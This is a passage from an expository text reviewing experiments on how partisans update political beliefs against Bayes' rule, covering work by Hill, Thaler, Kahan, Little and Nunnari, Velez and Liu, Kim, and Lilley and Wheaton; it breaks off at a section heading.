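Researchers have several ways to avoid relying on people's own estimates of how strong information is. Hill and Michael Thaler use messages whose reliability the experimenter controls, so they know what Bayes' rule requires. Little and Nunnari keep the information the same and change its order, which should make no difference to a Bayesian's final belief. Lilley and Wheaton compare how people respond to a statement when it is presented as fact and when it is only hypothetical, on the theory that people have less reason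 to resist a hypothetical. Celniker (2022), in *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases*, explores hiding whether evidence supports people's views until they have judged its quality. *Facts Over Partisanship* (2025) reports that partisans began with a bias towards their own side but learned to trust credible sources from either party when given feedback about which sources had been right. Merola argues in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that nobody has yet cleanly carried out the most direct test, which would change the motive and leave everything else alone.

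## How far people depart from Bayes' rule when the strength of evidence is known

An experimenter can fix the strength of a message by writing it herself and telling people how often such messages are right. Hill's experiment used a computer that was right three times out of four, like the fact-checker in the earlier examples. This let him compare people's beliefs with what Bayes' rule required, without first finding out how reliable they thought newspapers, scientists or prosecutors were.

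### Learning from a computer that is right three times in four

In September 2015, Hill recruited 990 American adults online. Each judged two of six political statements, one that would favour the Democrats if true and one that would favour the Republicans. One true statement was that median household income, adjusted for inflation, fell by more than 4% between 2009 and 2012, after Obama took office. Others were about unemployment, the national debt, abortion rates and candidates' shares of the vote.

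Participants first rated how likely a statement was to be true, from 0 to 100. The computer then gave them four signals, each either "true" or "false", and they rated the statement again after each one. They knew each signal had a three-in-four chance of being correct. They had 20 seconds for each rating, which left little time to look anything up.

Participants could win ten cents in each round, and a participant had the best chance of winning if he reported his true belief. After he said how likely a statement was to be true, the computer drew a random number between 0 and 100. If the number was below his answer, he won the money if the statement was true. If it was above his answer, he entered a lottery with that percentage chance of winning. If he thought the statement was 80% likely but answered 60, and the computer drew 70, he would get a 70% chance of winning instead of a bet he thought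 had an 80% chance. If he overstated his belief, he could be left with the bet when the lottery offered a better chance.

In logarithms, Bayes' rule adds the strength of the new information to the prior. Hill estimated a weight for each of the two terms:

log posterior odds = δ × log prior odds + β × log likelihood ratio

Here the prior is the participant's previous answer. Both weights are 1 for someone who follows Bayes' rule. If δ, the weight on the prior, is below 1, the earlier belief moves back towards 50% with each update, as if the person had forgotten part of what they knew.

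Across the political statements, participants gave signals 73% of the weight Bayes' rule prescribes (β = 0.73). They gave signals that agreed with their first answer 106% of that weight, which is statistically indistinguishable from full weight, and signals that disagreed 59%. By these figures, participants updated too cautiously overall and were biased towards their first answers.

Party made little difference to this bias. Participants overall gave agreeing signals 0.47 more weight than disagreeing ones, and the gap was 0.45 among Democrats and Republicans alone. Partisans therefore seemed no more biased than independents who started with the same beliefs, but fewer than 200 participants were independents, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

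Average belief moved towards the truth in both parties on all six statements. Democrats began 80% confident, and Republicans 68% confident, in the false statement that Mitt Romney won less than 48% of the two-party vote in 2012. Both ended near 50%. The only hint of backfire was that Republicans seemed to become surer that incomes had fallen under Obama after seeing "false" signals about it. That estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from no effect, and one odd result is unsurprising among so many combinations of party, statement and signal.

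People still learned less than Bayes' rule implies they should have. Average belief in the true statement about incomes rose from 57.8% to 73.5%. Hill notes that three true signals and one false one would take a Bayesian from 57.8% to 92.5%. This comparison overstates the shortfall a little, because the computer drew each signal at random and some participants saw two or more false ones. Averaged over every possible run of four signals, Bayesians who all started at 57.8% would end at about 83%. That is a rise of about 25 points, compared with about 16 for the participants.

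### The weight people gave to their own earlier beliefs

Summaries of this experiment usually give the weights on the signals but omit δ, the weight on the prior, which was only about 0.6 and greatly changes what those weights mean. The table applies Hill's estimates to people who start with different degrees of confidence in a claim and then see one signal. The weights on the prior and the signal are 0.60 and 0.59 when the signal disagrees with the first answer, and 0.52 and 1.06 when it agrees.

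| Belief before the signal | After a disagreeing signal: Bayes' rule | After a disagreeing signal: estimated | After an agreeing signal: Bayes' rule | After an agreeing signal: estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 33% | 40% | 82% | 80% |
| 80% | 57% | 55% | 92% | 87% |
| 95% | 86% | 75% | 98% | 94% |

The person who starts at 60% fits the usual summary, since he resists the disagreeing signal and gives the agreeing one almost full weight. The person who starts at 80% gives the disagreeing signal only 59% of its weight, yet he ends at 55%, slightly below where Bayes' rule would put him, because his prior has slipped towards 50% by enough to offset the discounting. After the agreeing signal, he ends further below the Bayesian answer. He therefore "discounts" unwelcome information if we measure the weight he gives the signal, but not if we measure his final belief.

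The last row is hard to take literally, because it implies that someone who is 95% sure becomes slightly less sure when the computer's signal supports his belief. A δ that low would also limit how much people could ever learn. With a prior weight of 0.61 and a signal weight of 0.73, average belief in a true statement would stay around 74% even after an endless run of signals that were right three times in four. Someone who gave the signals too little weight but kept full weight on the prior would eventually approach certainty.

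A likelier explanation is that people's answers are noisy. Someone who types 95 may have only a vague feeling that the statement is probably true, and their next answer will tend to be less extreme whatever signal they receive. This regression to the mean pulls the estimate of δ below 1 even if people remember everything.

Noise of this kind can also look like bias. Imagine people who are all exactly 80% confident of a claim, but whose first answers vary between 70% and 87%. They see a disagreeing signal, follow Bayes' rule and answer 57%. Their first answers do not predict their second ones, so the regression gives the prior no weight. But people still lean towards the claim after a signal against it, and with no weight on the prior, the regression can fit this only by giving the signal a negative weight. By the same logic, an agreeing signal would get more than double its proper weight.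 These people would seem heavily biased although their only mistake was in reporting their first belief. In Hill's data, earlier answers did predict later ones, so the distortion must be much milder, but it could account for part of the gap between 106% and 59%.

Hill examined one source of noise, people's preference for round numbers, by simulating perfect Bayesians who rounded every new answer to the nearest multiple of five. They appeared to give signals a weight of 0.77 and their priors 0.82. The real participants' weights were 0.70 and 0.62, including the questions about an intelligence quiz. Rounding could explain much of the caution towards signals, though the simulation exaggerates its effect because many participants didn't round. It explains less of the low weight on priors.

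The averages also combine people who responded very differently. In about 24% of the five-question political rounds, the participant never changed their answer, and 58 people never changed an answer in the whole experiment. Some of them may have distrusted the computer, and some were probably just clicking through.

### Caution about matters with no politics in them

If partisan motives caused the caution, people should update fully on other subjects. Hill also gave his participants a three-minute intelligence quiz and asked how likely they were to have scored in the top half (for some, the bottom half) of an earlier group of 50. They gave signals about their scores a weight of 0.64, slightly less than they gave signals about politics.

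People may care about their intelligence as much as about their party, so in 2016 he asked 395 others about the length of a January day in Doha, the capital of Qatar. They gave signals about Doha a weight of 0.85, compared with 0.70 for political signals, a difference that could be due to chance. They were also biased towards their first answers, giving agreeing signals about Doha 0.31 more weight than disagreeing ones, compared with 0.44 for politics. The length of a day in Doha is not a partisan question, so much of the bias must come from something other than partisan motives, such as noise or attachment to one's first answer.

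Economists have long found similar caution in the laboratory. Hill cites an experiment by Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt in which people learned partly by watching what others chose. Their participants followed Bayes' rule to about the same degree as Hill's, 73%. Partisans who update too little after a correction may therefore be treating it as they treat most information.

### A message that should teach a Bayesian nothing

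People underreact so much to all evidence that a small partisan difference can be lost in the noise, which makes motives hard to detect. *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2022) avoided this problem by using messages to which a Bayesian should not react at all.

He asked participants for numbers they could not know exactly. One question gave the American murder and manslaughter rate in 2008, 54 per million people, and asked for the rate in 2016, at the end of Obama's presidency. Participants gave the median of their belief, the number they thought the truth was equally likely to be above or below. They then read a message that the answer was greater or less than their guess. The message came from either "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong, and participants estimated how likely it was to be from True News. More accurate answers gave them a better chance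 of a $10 bonus.

Suppose a Republican guesses 60 and reads that the answer is greater than 60. If the message is from True News, the rate must be above 60, and if it is from Fake News, the rate must be below 60. She has just said that each of these has a 50% chance. The message was therefore equally likely from either source, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it should not affect her trust in the source. The same is true if she reads that the answer is less than 60. Her prior beliefs about crime cannot justify treating the two messages differently, because the message is always relative to her own guess.

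A motivated reader would trust the first message more, since a rise in murders under Obama suits her party. Thaler represents this by adding a term to Bayes' rule:

log odds of True News after the message = log odds before + log likelihood ratio + φ × (*m*<sub>true</sub> − *m*<sub>fake</sub>)

Here *m*<sub>true</sub> and *m*<sub>fake</sub> measure how attractive it is to believe that the message came from True News or from Fake News, and φ measures how strongly this affects the person. A Bayesian has a φ of zero. A motivated reader behaves as if he had received a second message supporting what he wants to be true.

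About 1,000 Americans took part in June 2018, and the main analysis covers the 897 who preferred one party. They rated messages that suited their party 9.1 percentage points more likely to be from True News than messages that didn't (standard error 0.6), a gap too large to be plausibly due to chance. The difference was clear on eight of nine political topics, including climate change, refugees and racial discrimination. Ratings of messages on neutral topics, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between. The gap grew with the strength of party preference. On the fitted trend, it was about 4 points among people who only slightly preferred one party and would reach about 14 among those who gave one party the highest possible rating and the other the lowest.

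Half the participants could also revise their guesses. They more often followed messages that suited their party, apparently because they trusted those messages more. They were also more likely to follow a message that took them further from the average guess than one that brought them closer to it. People's guesses can therefore move further apart after they read messages that contain no information.

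Every True News message told a participant which way his guess was wrong, so it was a kind of correction. Fake News messages pointed him away from the truth. On political topics, people rated True News messages about six points less likely to be true than Fake News messages, but on neutral topics they did not. Thaler's explanation is that earlier motivated reasoning had helped produce the errors, so a person's mistakes tend to lie in the direction he finds attractive.

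He repeated the experiment a year later with 982 people who preferred one party. The gap was 7.1 points on questions with the original wording and 3.5 points on the other questions, so the effect is real but its size depends on the questions.

### Whether the first guesses were really medians

The argument fails if people's guesses were not their medians. For example, some participants may have misunderstood what a median is and given their mean instead. But the result was similar among participants whose guess was exactly halfway between the upper and lower limits they also had to give, and for these people the median and mean should be roughly equal. The argument still holds if some people thought that Fake News sent true and false messages at random, because a Bayesian would still learn nothing about the source.

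Another possibility is that people guess hastily and then reconsider when the message appears. A Republican might say 56 because the question has just mentioned 54, then decide that the true figure is probably higher. She would then be right to find "greater than 56" more credible than "less than 56". Even a guess that differs only slightly from her considered view can produce a gap in her ratings. If she believes the sources are equally likely and, on reflection, puts the chance that the truth lies on her party's side of her guess at 54.5% instead of 50%, she will rate the two messages nine percentage points apart.

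Thaler replies that people spent equally long, about 15 seconds, on messages that suited their party and on ones that didn't. This shows that they did not think harder about one kind of message, but reconsidering could still have led them towards their party's side in both cases. He accepts that this explanation overlaps with his own, since something about the second screen would have to bring the partisan answer to mind. His evidence for a partisan distortion is still the cleanest of its kind, but it depends on people stating their medians quite precisely.

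### How caution and partisan motives fit together

Hill found that partisans learn much like other people, and Thaler found that they favour their own side. These results are compatible because caution and motives affect the calculation differently. Caution multiplies the strength of the evidence, so it cannot create a difference between the two messages in Thaler's experiment, where the evidence has no strength. Motives add a separate effect, which is clearest when there is no evidence.

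On average, people gave political messages a 57% chance of being true, so a gap of nine points means about 62% for congenial messages and 53% for uncongenial ones. The addition is therefore roughly as strong as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 in favour of each congenial message and against each uncongenial one. Hill's signals had a ratio of 3, which is about six times as strong on a logarithmic scale.

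Suppose the same motive affected the reader who is 80% confident of a false claim. A three-to-one correction should take him to 57%. If he dislikes the correction, it has the effect of a 2.5-to-one correction and takes him to 62%, and if he welcomes it, it has the effect of a 3.6-to-one correction and takes him to 53%. In both cases he moves a long way in the right direction, and a small experiment might not detect the difference. But a vague correction with a ratio of only 1.2 would not move an unwilling reader at all, and a still weaker one would move him the wrong way. Motives of this size could therefore matter a lot for hints and rumours while barely weakening a clear, credible correction.

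The two experiments also asked people to judge different things. Hill told participants how reliable the computer was, which left them little to decide about the source. Thaler asked them to decide whether the source was honest, and on Kahan's account this is the kind of judgement that loyalty affects. Thaler's topics were also more heated than the vote shares and debt figures in Hill's experiment.

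### Whether better reasoners are more biased

On many disputed facts, including climate change and vaccine safety, the Americans who disagree most along party lines are the best educated or the most comfortable with numbers. Kahan argues that this happens because partisans use their reasoning skills to defend their side, and the most skilled do it best. If he is right, teaching people to reason better could make misperceptions harder to correct.

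The best-known evidence comes from *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), by Kahan, Ellen Peters and two colleagues, who gave people a small table of results that is easy to misread. In a version from a later study, 25 of the patients who used a new skin cream got better and 7 got worse, while 32 of those who did not use it got better and 18 got worse. The recovery rate was higher with the cream, at 78% compared with 64%, but a hasty reader may think the cream doesn't work because more people recovered without it.

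Kahan and his colleagues chose numbers for which the obvious shortcuts always gave the wrong answer. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers did much better than others. When the same table was about a ban on carrying concealed handguns, answers divided along political lines, and the most numerate were the most divided. The researchers concluded that numerate people work through the figures when their first impression is unwelcome and stop early when it is welcome, a pattern they called motivated numeracy.

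A large online replication reported similar results, but Baker, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information*, did not find the same pattern. They gave 1,202 people six tables each, on subjects that included gun control, Obama's health reform and climate change, and made the arithmetic easy, intermediate or difficult. At every level of difficulty, both liberals and conservatives did better when the right answer suited their own side. Numerate people made fewer mistakes whether the right answer was welcome or unwelcome, but the gap between the two was about as large among them as among everyone else.

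The two studies do not flatly contradict each other. The shortcuts often gave the right answer in the tables Baker and colleagues used, which the team admits was an oversight. Kahan's theory applies when there is a tempting mistake that only skilled readers can detect, and most of these tables lacked one. Baker's participants were also more numerate than Kahan's. Motivated numeracy may exist only where the data are misleading at first glance, which would make it a narrower phenomenon than Kahan proposed.

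It is harder to explain why partisan mistakes persist on the easy tables, because someone who can see from a table that the cream works should also be able to see that a gun law does. Baker and colleagues suggest that some people deliberately gave the wrong answer, or said what they believed about gun laws instead of what the table showed. The second explanation doesn't require a motive, though it does mean that people ignored the instructions.

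Reading a table correctly is also different from changing one's mind, so Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, tested whether better reasoners depart further from Bayes' rule. In their first study, 501 Americans judged 16 real claims from fact-checking sites. Half the claims would favour one party if true, and half the other. After giving a first answer on each claim, participants saw a signal that was right two times in three. They later judged all the claims again, then took seven reasoning puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem.

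People who did better on the puzzles ended up with beliefs closer to those Bayes' rule prescribes. The association was small, but it recurred in a second study of 1,004 people. Tappin and colleagues also ran a version in which nobody saw the signals, to check whether good reasoners simply gave steadier answers. The association disappeared in that version, so steadier answers do not seem to explain it.

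In both studies, people with higher puzzle scores responded more strongly to welcome signals, relative to unwelcome ones, than people with lower scores did, as Kahan would expect. But the people with low scores tended to lean against their own party, moving too far after unwelcome signals or not far enough after welcome ones. Those with high scores mostly didn't do this, and came closer to Bayes' rule. A researcher without a Bayesian benchmark might have concluded that better reasoning makes people more partisan.

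In the second study, Tappin and colleagues told participants only that the signals were right more often than not, and asked each of them to estimate how often. People changed their beliefs too little when judged by their own estimates. In the first study, average beliefs had been close to the Bayesian benchmark when judged by the true rate of two in three. Participants can know the stated reliability of a source and still not apply it, and how cautious they appear depends partly on whether researchers use the true rate or the participants' own estimates.

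The same participants also rated whether each signal was accurate. On this task, the best reasoners did divide most along party lines, as they had in an earlier experiment by Kahan. This does not necessarily show bias, because anyone who already believes a claim has reason to think a signal that supports it is more likely to be accurate. Better reasoners may just apply this reasoning more consistently.

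Hill's data agree with the benchmark study. Participants with higher scores on his quiz gave signals 82% of their proper weight, compared with 67% for those with lower scores, and favoured agreeing signals somewhat less. Hill estimated larger biases among primary voters than among other people, and among liberals and conservatives than among moderates, though these differences are uncertain. Political commitment may distort learning more than skill does.

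### What artificial signals say about real corrections

These experiments show that most people can change a political belief in roughly the right way when they know how reliable the source is. The finding matters because someone who could not accept unwelcome facts would fail to do this even in an experiment. But the experiments leave out much of what might make real corrections fail.

Few participants held firm beliefs at the start. Average confidence in Hill's statements began between about 57% and 75%, and facts such as Romney's exact share of the vote are central to hardly anyone's political identity. Tappin and colleagues warn against applying their results to entrenched issues such as gun control. In Kuklinski and his co-authors' terms, the participants were mostly uninformed, while the dispute is largely about people who are misinformed.

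Participants also could not choose what to see, and no politician told them to ignore the computer. They answered within minutes, before they had time to forget. Real fact-checks do not come with a stated accuracy rate, so readers have to estimate one, and Thaler's results suggest that partisan wishes affect their estimates.

Hill also suggests that people might learn better outside the laboratory. His participants reported their beliefs by an unfamiliar method, whereas people have years of practice with their own newspapers and friends. A correction may also come with reasons, unlike a bare "false". He therefore leaves open whether people outside the laboratory learn better or worse than his participants did.

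Opinion polls are real political news whose strength is roughly known, because a poll's sample size indicates how precise it should be. In *Learning from Polls During Electoral Campaigns*, Stoetzer, Leemann and Traunmueller (2022) showed people a series of polls from an invented two-party race and measured how far each poll moved their expectations. People treated the polls as less precise than the sample sizes implied but still gave them more weight than their own earlier expectations. Groups that started with different expectations tended to converge.

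In a second experiment, Stoetzer and colleagues varied which party's candidate was ahead and whether the polls came from MSNBC, which leans liberal, or Fox News. Democrats in particular adjusted their expectations quickly when their candidate was winning and slowly when he was losing. The channel made no clear difference. According to their model, people who disliked the results gave more weight to their earlier expectations but did not consider the polls less precise. This differs somewhat from Hill's finding that the weight on the prior hardly differed between agreeing and disagreeing signals.

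People who learn this slowly would still reach the correct view over a campaign as polls accumulated, provided that the race stayed stable. Hill gives a real example of slow change, from polls on whether O. J. Simpson murdered Nicole Brown Simpson and Ron Goldman. Between 1994 and 2015, the share who thought him definitely or probably guilty rose from 63% to 83% among white Americans and from 22% to 57% among black Americans. Nobody controlled what these people heard over the 21 years, so the figures cannot show how well they weighed it, but the gap between the groups shrank from 41 points to 26.

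## Whether a motive changes how people read real political arguments

Hill and Thaler could say what their participants should have believed because they used artificial messages. Some researchers who use real endorsements and arguments do without this benchmark by showing everyone the same information and varying either people's motives or the point at which a motive can take effect. If they assign the motive at random, people with and without it will on average have the same prior beliefs and the same trust in sources, so neither can explain why the groups respond differently. This avoids the problem of observational equivalence, as long as the treatment changes only the motive.

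### Why the order of information should not matter

Little and Nunnari base their test on a property of Bayes' rule. Each new piece of information multiplies a person's odds by some factor, and the order doesn't affect the result. Suppose a Democrat thinks there is a 50% chance that she would favour a ballot measure if she knew everything about it. Hearing that Democratic politicians support it doubles her odds, and reading a good argument against it halves them. She ends at 50% in either order.

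The order makes no difference to the final belief, even if one piece of information changes what another means. Little and Nunnari imagine an argument that is conclusive if a person's own party endorses the measure and worthless otherwise. If someone reads such an argument against the measure before she knows who endorses it, her confidence in the measure drops from 50% to 25%, and then to zero when she learns that her party does. If she learns of the endorsement first, her confidence stays at 50% until she reads the argument, and then drops to zero.

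A motive can make the order of endorsement and argument matter by changing how much weight people give the argument. Suppose the Democrat wants her party to be right, so she gives only half weight to arguments against measures she knows it supports. If she hears of its endorsement before she reads the argument, she ends at about 59%. If she hears of it afterwards, she has already given the argument full weight, and she ends at 50%. When Republicans support the measure instead, which halves her odds, she welcomes an argument against it, so she gives it full weight in either order and ends at 20%. Her final estimate is therefore higher when her own party endorses the measure than when Republicans do, by 39 points if she sees the endorsement first and by 30 if she sees it last.

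The test would miss a motive if people learned their party's position and then reweighed the arguments they had already read. Little and Nunnari think this is unlikely because reconsidering every argument takes effort.

### Party endorsements of ballot measures

For their first study, Little and Nunnari recruited 1,500 Americans online, about half Democrats and half Republicans. They showed each person six recent state ballot measures, including Colorado's Proposition 131 of 2024, which would have introduced ranked-choice voting. Every measure had supporters and opponents in both parties, so the researchers could truthfully list two Democrats in favour and two Republicans against, or the reverse.

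Participants read a neutral description and gave the probability that they would vote for the measure. They then saw the list of politicians and a short real argument for or against the measure, in random order, and gave the probability again.

Little and Nunnari found that participants' support for a measure was about 12 points higher when they saw that their own party endorsed it than when they saw that the other party did. Reading an argument for the measure, rather than one against it, raised support by only about five points. The endorsement had no more effect when people saw it before the argument, although it should have if a partisan motive changed how they read the argument. The estimated difference was −0.8 points, with a standard error of 0.9, so it could easily be chance. The order made no detectable difference in any of the partisan groups they examined. Participants were also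 no better at remembering arguments that suited a party position they already knew.

The same participants did many of the things that researchers have often taken as signs of motivated reasoning. On a 100-point scale, they rated arguments about ten points higher when these agreed with their first opinion. They also gave lower ratings to arguments that conflicted with what they knew of their party's position. As Little and Nunnari point out, sincere prior beliefs could explain all of this.

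The null result still allows for some discounting of uncongenial arguments, because one short argument did not move people far. If an argument for a measure leaves support five points higher than an argument against it, each moves people by roughly two and a half points. So even if people had ignored every uncongenial argument once they knew their party's position, the effect of the endorsement would have grown by only about two and a half points. The estimates rule out growth of more than about one point, so people can't have ignored uncongenial arguments completely, but they could still have discounted them by up to two fifths.

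Little and Nunnari acknowledge that they had to use proposals without a settled party line. People already know where the parties stand on abortion, so an experimenter cannot choose when they find out. But a Republican may care very little whether his party is right about ranked-choice voting. The study therefore shows how partisans judge unfamiliar proposals, where the motive may have been too weak to detect. The participants also came from an online panel, which may not represent the public.

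### Arguing for an assigned side

Partisans argue about proposals as well as evaluating them, and Little and Nunnari's second study tested whether arguing changes how they read political arguments. The researchers again recruited 1,500 partisans, used three of the same measures and left out any mention of party. For each measure, they randomly assigned each participant to write an argument for or against it. One of the three arguments would compete with another participant's for a bonus, which gave participants a reason to write well.

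Some participants learned their side before they read four short pieces of information about the measure, and the rest learned it afterwards. Everyone then wrote the argument and gave their probability of voting for the measure.

Among people who learned which side they would argue only after seeing the information, those who argued for the measure ended up 7.1 points more favourable to it than those who argued against it. Among people who knew their side from the start, the gap was 4.7 points larger, at nearly 12 points. The standard error of that 4.7-point increase was 1.3, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Democrats and Republicans behaved similarly. When participants estimated how many other people would support the measure, the effects were about half as large but still clear.

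This fits older research that Little and Nunnari describe. In 1995, Linda Babcock and her colleagues reported bargaining experiments in which people's judgements of fairness shifted more towards their own side when they knew which side they were on before reading about the dispute. Uri Gneezy and others found a similar order effect in 2020, and Peter Schwardmann and his co-authors found that contestants at two international debating competitions moved towards the positions they had to defend. However, a later experiment found no order effect when people were making a consumption decision and had no argument to win.

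Participants may have thought they ought to agree with whatever they had just written. That could explain the 7.1 points but hardly the extra 4.7, since both groups wrote arguments. The effect of timing is harder to rule out. People who knew their side early moved towards it both when they learned it and when they wrote the argument, and they had longer to think of arguments of their own.

Little and Nunnari therefore looked at the answers that participants gave between the pieces of information. While reading, people preparing to argue for the measure moved about two points towards it relative to people preparing to argue against it. This accounts for roughly half of the extra effect, though the researchers had not planned this analysis. The strength of the information also suggests that reading explains only part of the effect. Replacing four unfavourable items with four favourable ones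 raised support by about ten points, so people who ignored everything that did not help their side would have moved apart by only about five. They are unlikely to have ignored quite that much, so some of the 4.7 points probably came from their own thoughts.

The motive in this study was also to persuade, which does not require wanting to believe. A barrister can reasonably search a file for useful facts. She makes a mistake only if she later forgets that she read selectively and treats what she remembers as a fair sample. Little and Nunnari cite a 2025 study by Yunhao Zhang and David Rand in which paying people to attend to particular information had a similar effect to assigning them a position. In Little and Nunnari's own study, participants used helpful items in their arguments slightly more often if they had known their side while reading, but they did not clearly remember those items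 better.

### Civil and hostile attacks on people's strongest opinions

Few people feel strongly about ranked-choice voting, and defenders of the motivational view have long said that people have little reason to defend weak opinions. Yamil Velez, who studied at Stony Brook, where Taber and Lodge ran their experiments, explains in New Instruments' *The Fairest Test* that he wanted to test their theory under the conditions most favourable to it. In five experiments reported in *Confronting Core Issues*, Velez and Liu (2024) asked people to name a political issue they cared deeply about and state their position. A language model, GPT-3, then wrote arguments about that position.

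The opinions were strong. In the first experiment, participants' average certainty was 97 out of 100, and 71% chose the maximum. This left little room for certainty to rise, so Velez and Liu devised new scales for the last two experiments. One measured willingness to defend the position in situations such as a public interview, and the other measured willingness to make sacrifices for it.

| Experiment | People recruited | What they read | Main effects |
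|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,141 | Four short arguments: all for, all against, or two of each | No change in strength of opinion; certainty fell by 0.9 points out of 100 in one comparison of four |
| 2 | 1,591 | The same, a week after the first questions | No change in strength; certainty fell by up to 0.18 points on a nine-point scale |
| 3 | 2,000 | A passionate but civil paragraph against, or an unrelated text | Strength fell by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale; certainty did not change |
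| 4 | 2,017 | A hostile paragraph against, or an unrelated text | Willingness to defend rose by 0.19 points; willingness to bear costs rose by 0.18 |
| 5 | 1,922 | A civil paragraph, a hostile one, or an unrelated text | Civil: defend −0.22, bear costs +0.09 (could be chance). Hostile: defend −0.02 (could be chance), bear costs +0.20 |

In the first two experiments, Velez and Liu also tried to change the motive directly. They told some participants to set their feelings aside and focus on the truth of each statement, and others not to worry about accuracy and to consider what the statement meant to them, given their beliefs. Neither instruction made opinions harden. In the first experiment, people disparaged opposing arguments in 25% of their written responses, compared with 9% for supporting arguments, but their opinions barely changed. As in the death penalty experiments, harsh judgements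 of an argument were a poor predictor of its effect on people's opinions.

In the fourth experiment, by contrast, the hostile paragraphs made people more willing to defend their position and to make sacrifices for it. A supporter of free college tuition, for example, read that it was "time to stop expecting handouts". The increase in willingness to make sacrifices was modest, though it equalled a little over half the difference between people with low and high political knowledge.

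Velez and Liu conclude that civil arguments moderate strong opinions and vitriolic ones polarize them. Their fifth experiment, the only one to compare the two directly, only partly supports this. The civil paragraph lowered scores on one scale and the hostile paragraph raised scores on the other, but neither clearly changed both. On willingness to bear costs, the paragraphs' effects differed by only 0.11 points, which is small enough to be due to chance.

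The design assigns the tone at random and holds the importance of the issue roughly constant, since everyone reads about something they care about. But the model wrote a new paragraph for each tone, so the arguments could differ too. Defending a belief also differs from holding it more strongly. Someone who learns that his opponents are contemptuous may reasonably decide that his cause needs more defenders, without becoming surer that he is right. Velez and Liu suggest another possibility, that people repay rudeness with rudeness. Most of these opinions concerned what the government should do, so the results are only indirect evidence on false beliefs about facts.

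### The same facts with and without hostility

In *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts*, Kim (2025) kept the facts the same and varied how hostile the context was. The facts concerned whether Obama's health reform was speeding up or slowing the growth of health costs, an issue both parties considered important.

In the first experiment, in 2016, 1,514 people read either an unrelated article or one that argued for or against the law with strong or weak evidence. Democrats and Republicans moved in the same direction, and often slightly closer together. Strong evidence moved them further than weak evidence, but weak evidence did not make them more partisan. Kim interviewed many of them again after about 80 and 160 days. The effects had mostly faded by then, and those of unwelcome information had faded no faster than those of welcome information. The result was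 the same after ten days in a separate experiment on the economy. These results count against the idea that partisans selectively forget unwelcome facts, though Kim allows that an imbalance could appear between the interviews.

The second experiment, in 2018, had 4,506 participants and began with a short writing task. Partisans wrote either about what dissatisfied them in their own party or about why they preferred it and disliked the other party. Participants then read a civil article about the law, an article with the same facts plus insults (such as calling Republicans in Washington "idiotic"), or an unrelated text.

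| Average movement towards the article's position, in percentage points | Congenial article | Uncongenial article |
|---|---|---|
| Critical of own party, civil article | 4 | 6 |
| Hostile to other party, uncivil article, or both | 7 | 3 |

Hostility nearly doubled the effect of welcome information and halved the effect of unwelcome information. In the hostile conditions, reading the same article widened the gap between the parties by about five points on average, whereas in the calm condition it narrowed the gap slightly. Beliefs about the law's effect on costs, a question of fact, followed much the same pattern as opinions of the law. Kim also simulated how unbiased Bayesians would respond, and only participants in the calm condition came close to the simulation.

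Because participants were randomly assigned to the writing tasks, the groups should not have differed in their knowledge, values or prior trust. This makes the experiment one of the better demonstrations that a partisan motive can affect how people read a realistic argument. Some other explanations remain possible. A Democrat may sensibly trust an article less when its author insults Democrats, since an insult is evidence about the writer. This could explain the effect of the insults but not that of the writing task, which also changed responses to civil articles. However, the task may have reminded people of actual reasons to distrust the other party, as well as provoking bad feelings about it. The task by itself did not change opinions of the health law, which suggests that those reasons were not directly about the law. The calm condition was also not quite neutral, since it asked partisans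 to criticise their own side.

Merola argues that any treatment with political content can change beliefs as well as motives, and designed an experiment to avoid this. More than 2,000 Americans received made-up feedback that they had done well or badly in an earlier survey, or that their answers were typical or unusual. The feedback was meant to change their self-esteem or sense of belonging before they played a version of Hill's learning game. The 2024 conference abstract describes the design but gives no results. Even a clear result would leave some doubt, since a general need to belong may differ from loyalty to a party.

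It is also uncertain whether unpleasant feelings make people resist correction. Petrova (2026), in *Why voters reject opposing facts*, reports a study in which strategies for managing emotions did not reduce the partisan divide over fact-checks. If hostility works by making people want to defend their side, calming them down afterwards may not help much.

### Facts as real or as hypothetical

A researcher can also try to remove a motive instead of provoking one. Lilley and Wheaton (2024), in *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, assumed that people have little reason to resist a fact while it is only hypothetical. They asked 2,000 Americans about five issues each, from nine that included climate change, taxes on the rich and policing. For each issue, participants guessed a figure, such as how many of the past 20 years NASA counted among the hottest on record.

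Some participants then learned that the true figure was 19 and gave their opinions on climate change. Others were not told the true figure and instead said what their opinions would be if it were 19, and if it were each of two other numbers. A comparison group gave their opinions without seeing any figure. Lilley and Wheaton used NASA as the source for both the guess and the answer, so distrust of NASA should not have created a difference between them.

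People who considered the true figure as a hypothetical said it would change their minds, but those who learned that it was true gave almost the same opinions as the comparison group. The difference was larger when the fact was unfavourable to a person's party, and it was statistically significant on five of the nine issues. Lilley and Wheaton conclude that motivated reasoning is pervasive.

The design holds the fact and its source constant, and researchers can use it without knowing how much anyone should update. But it relies on people predicting their own reactions accurately. People who answer the same question for three different figures in a row will almost certainly notice that the figure is supposed to matter. They may vary their answers because that seems to be the point of the exercise, or because they like to think of themselves as open-minded. Lilley and Wheaton suggest that people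 want to look open-minded, and treat this as part of the same phenomenon. But someone who overestimates their own open-mindedness may still read the real fact fairly.

The larger difference for unfavourable facts is not strong evidence of a motive, because those facts were also more surprising. Lilley and Wheaton counted a fact as unfavourable to a party if it was further from that party's typical guess than from the other party's. If people always predict twice as much change as they show, their error will be largest for the facts that surprise them most, even if they have no motive to resist.

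People who had given a hypothetical answer later learned the true figure and gave their real opinions. They mostly kept to what they had said on the original question, but not on a closely related one. For example, someone might promise to reconsider whether the police are systemically racist and do so, but hardly change his opinion on police budgets. A wish to appear consistent would produce this result, and so would a motive that affects the related answer when it can't affect the original one. A week later, the hypothetical answers had somewhat less influence on people's opinions.

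### Teams assigned by a sham personality test

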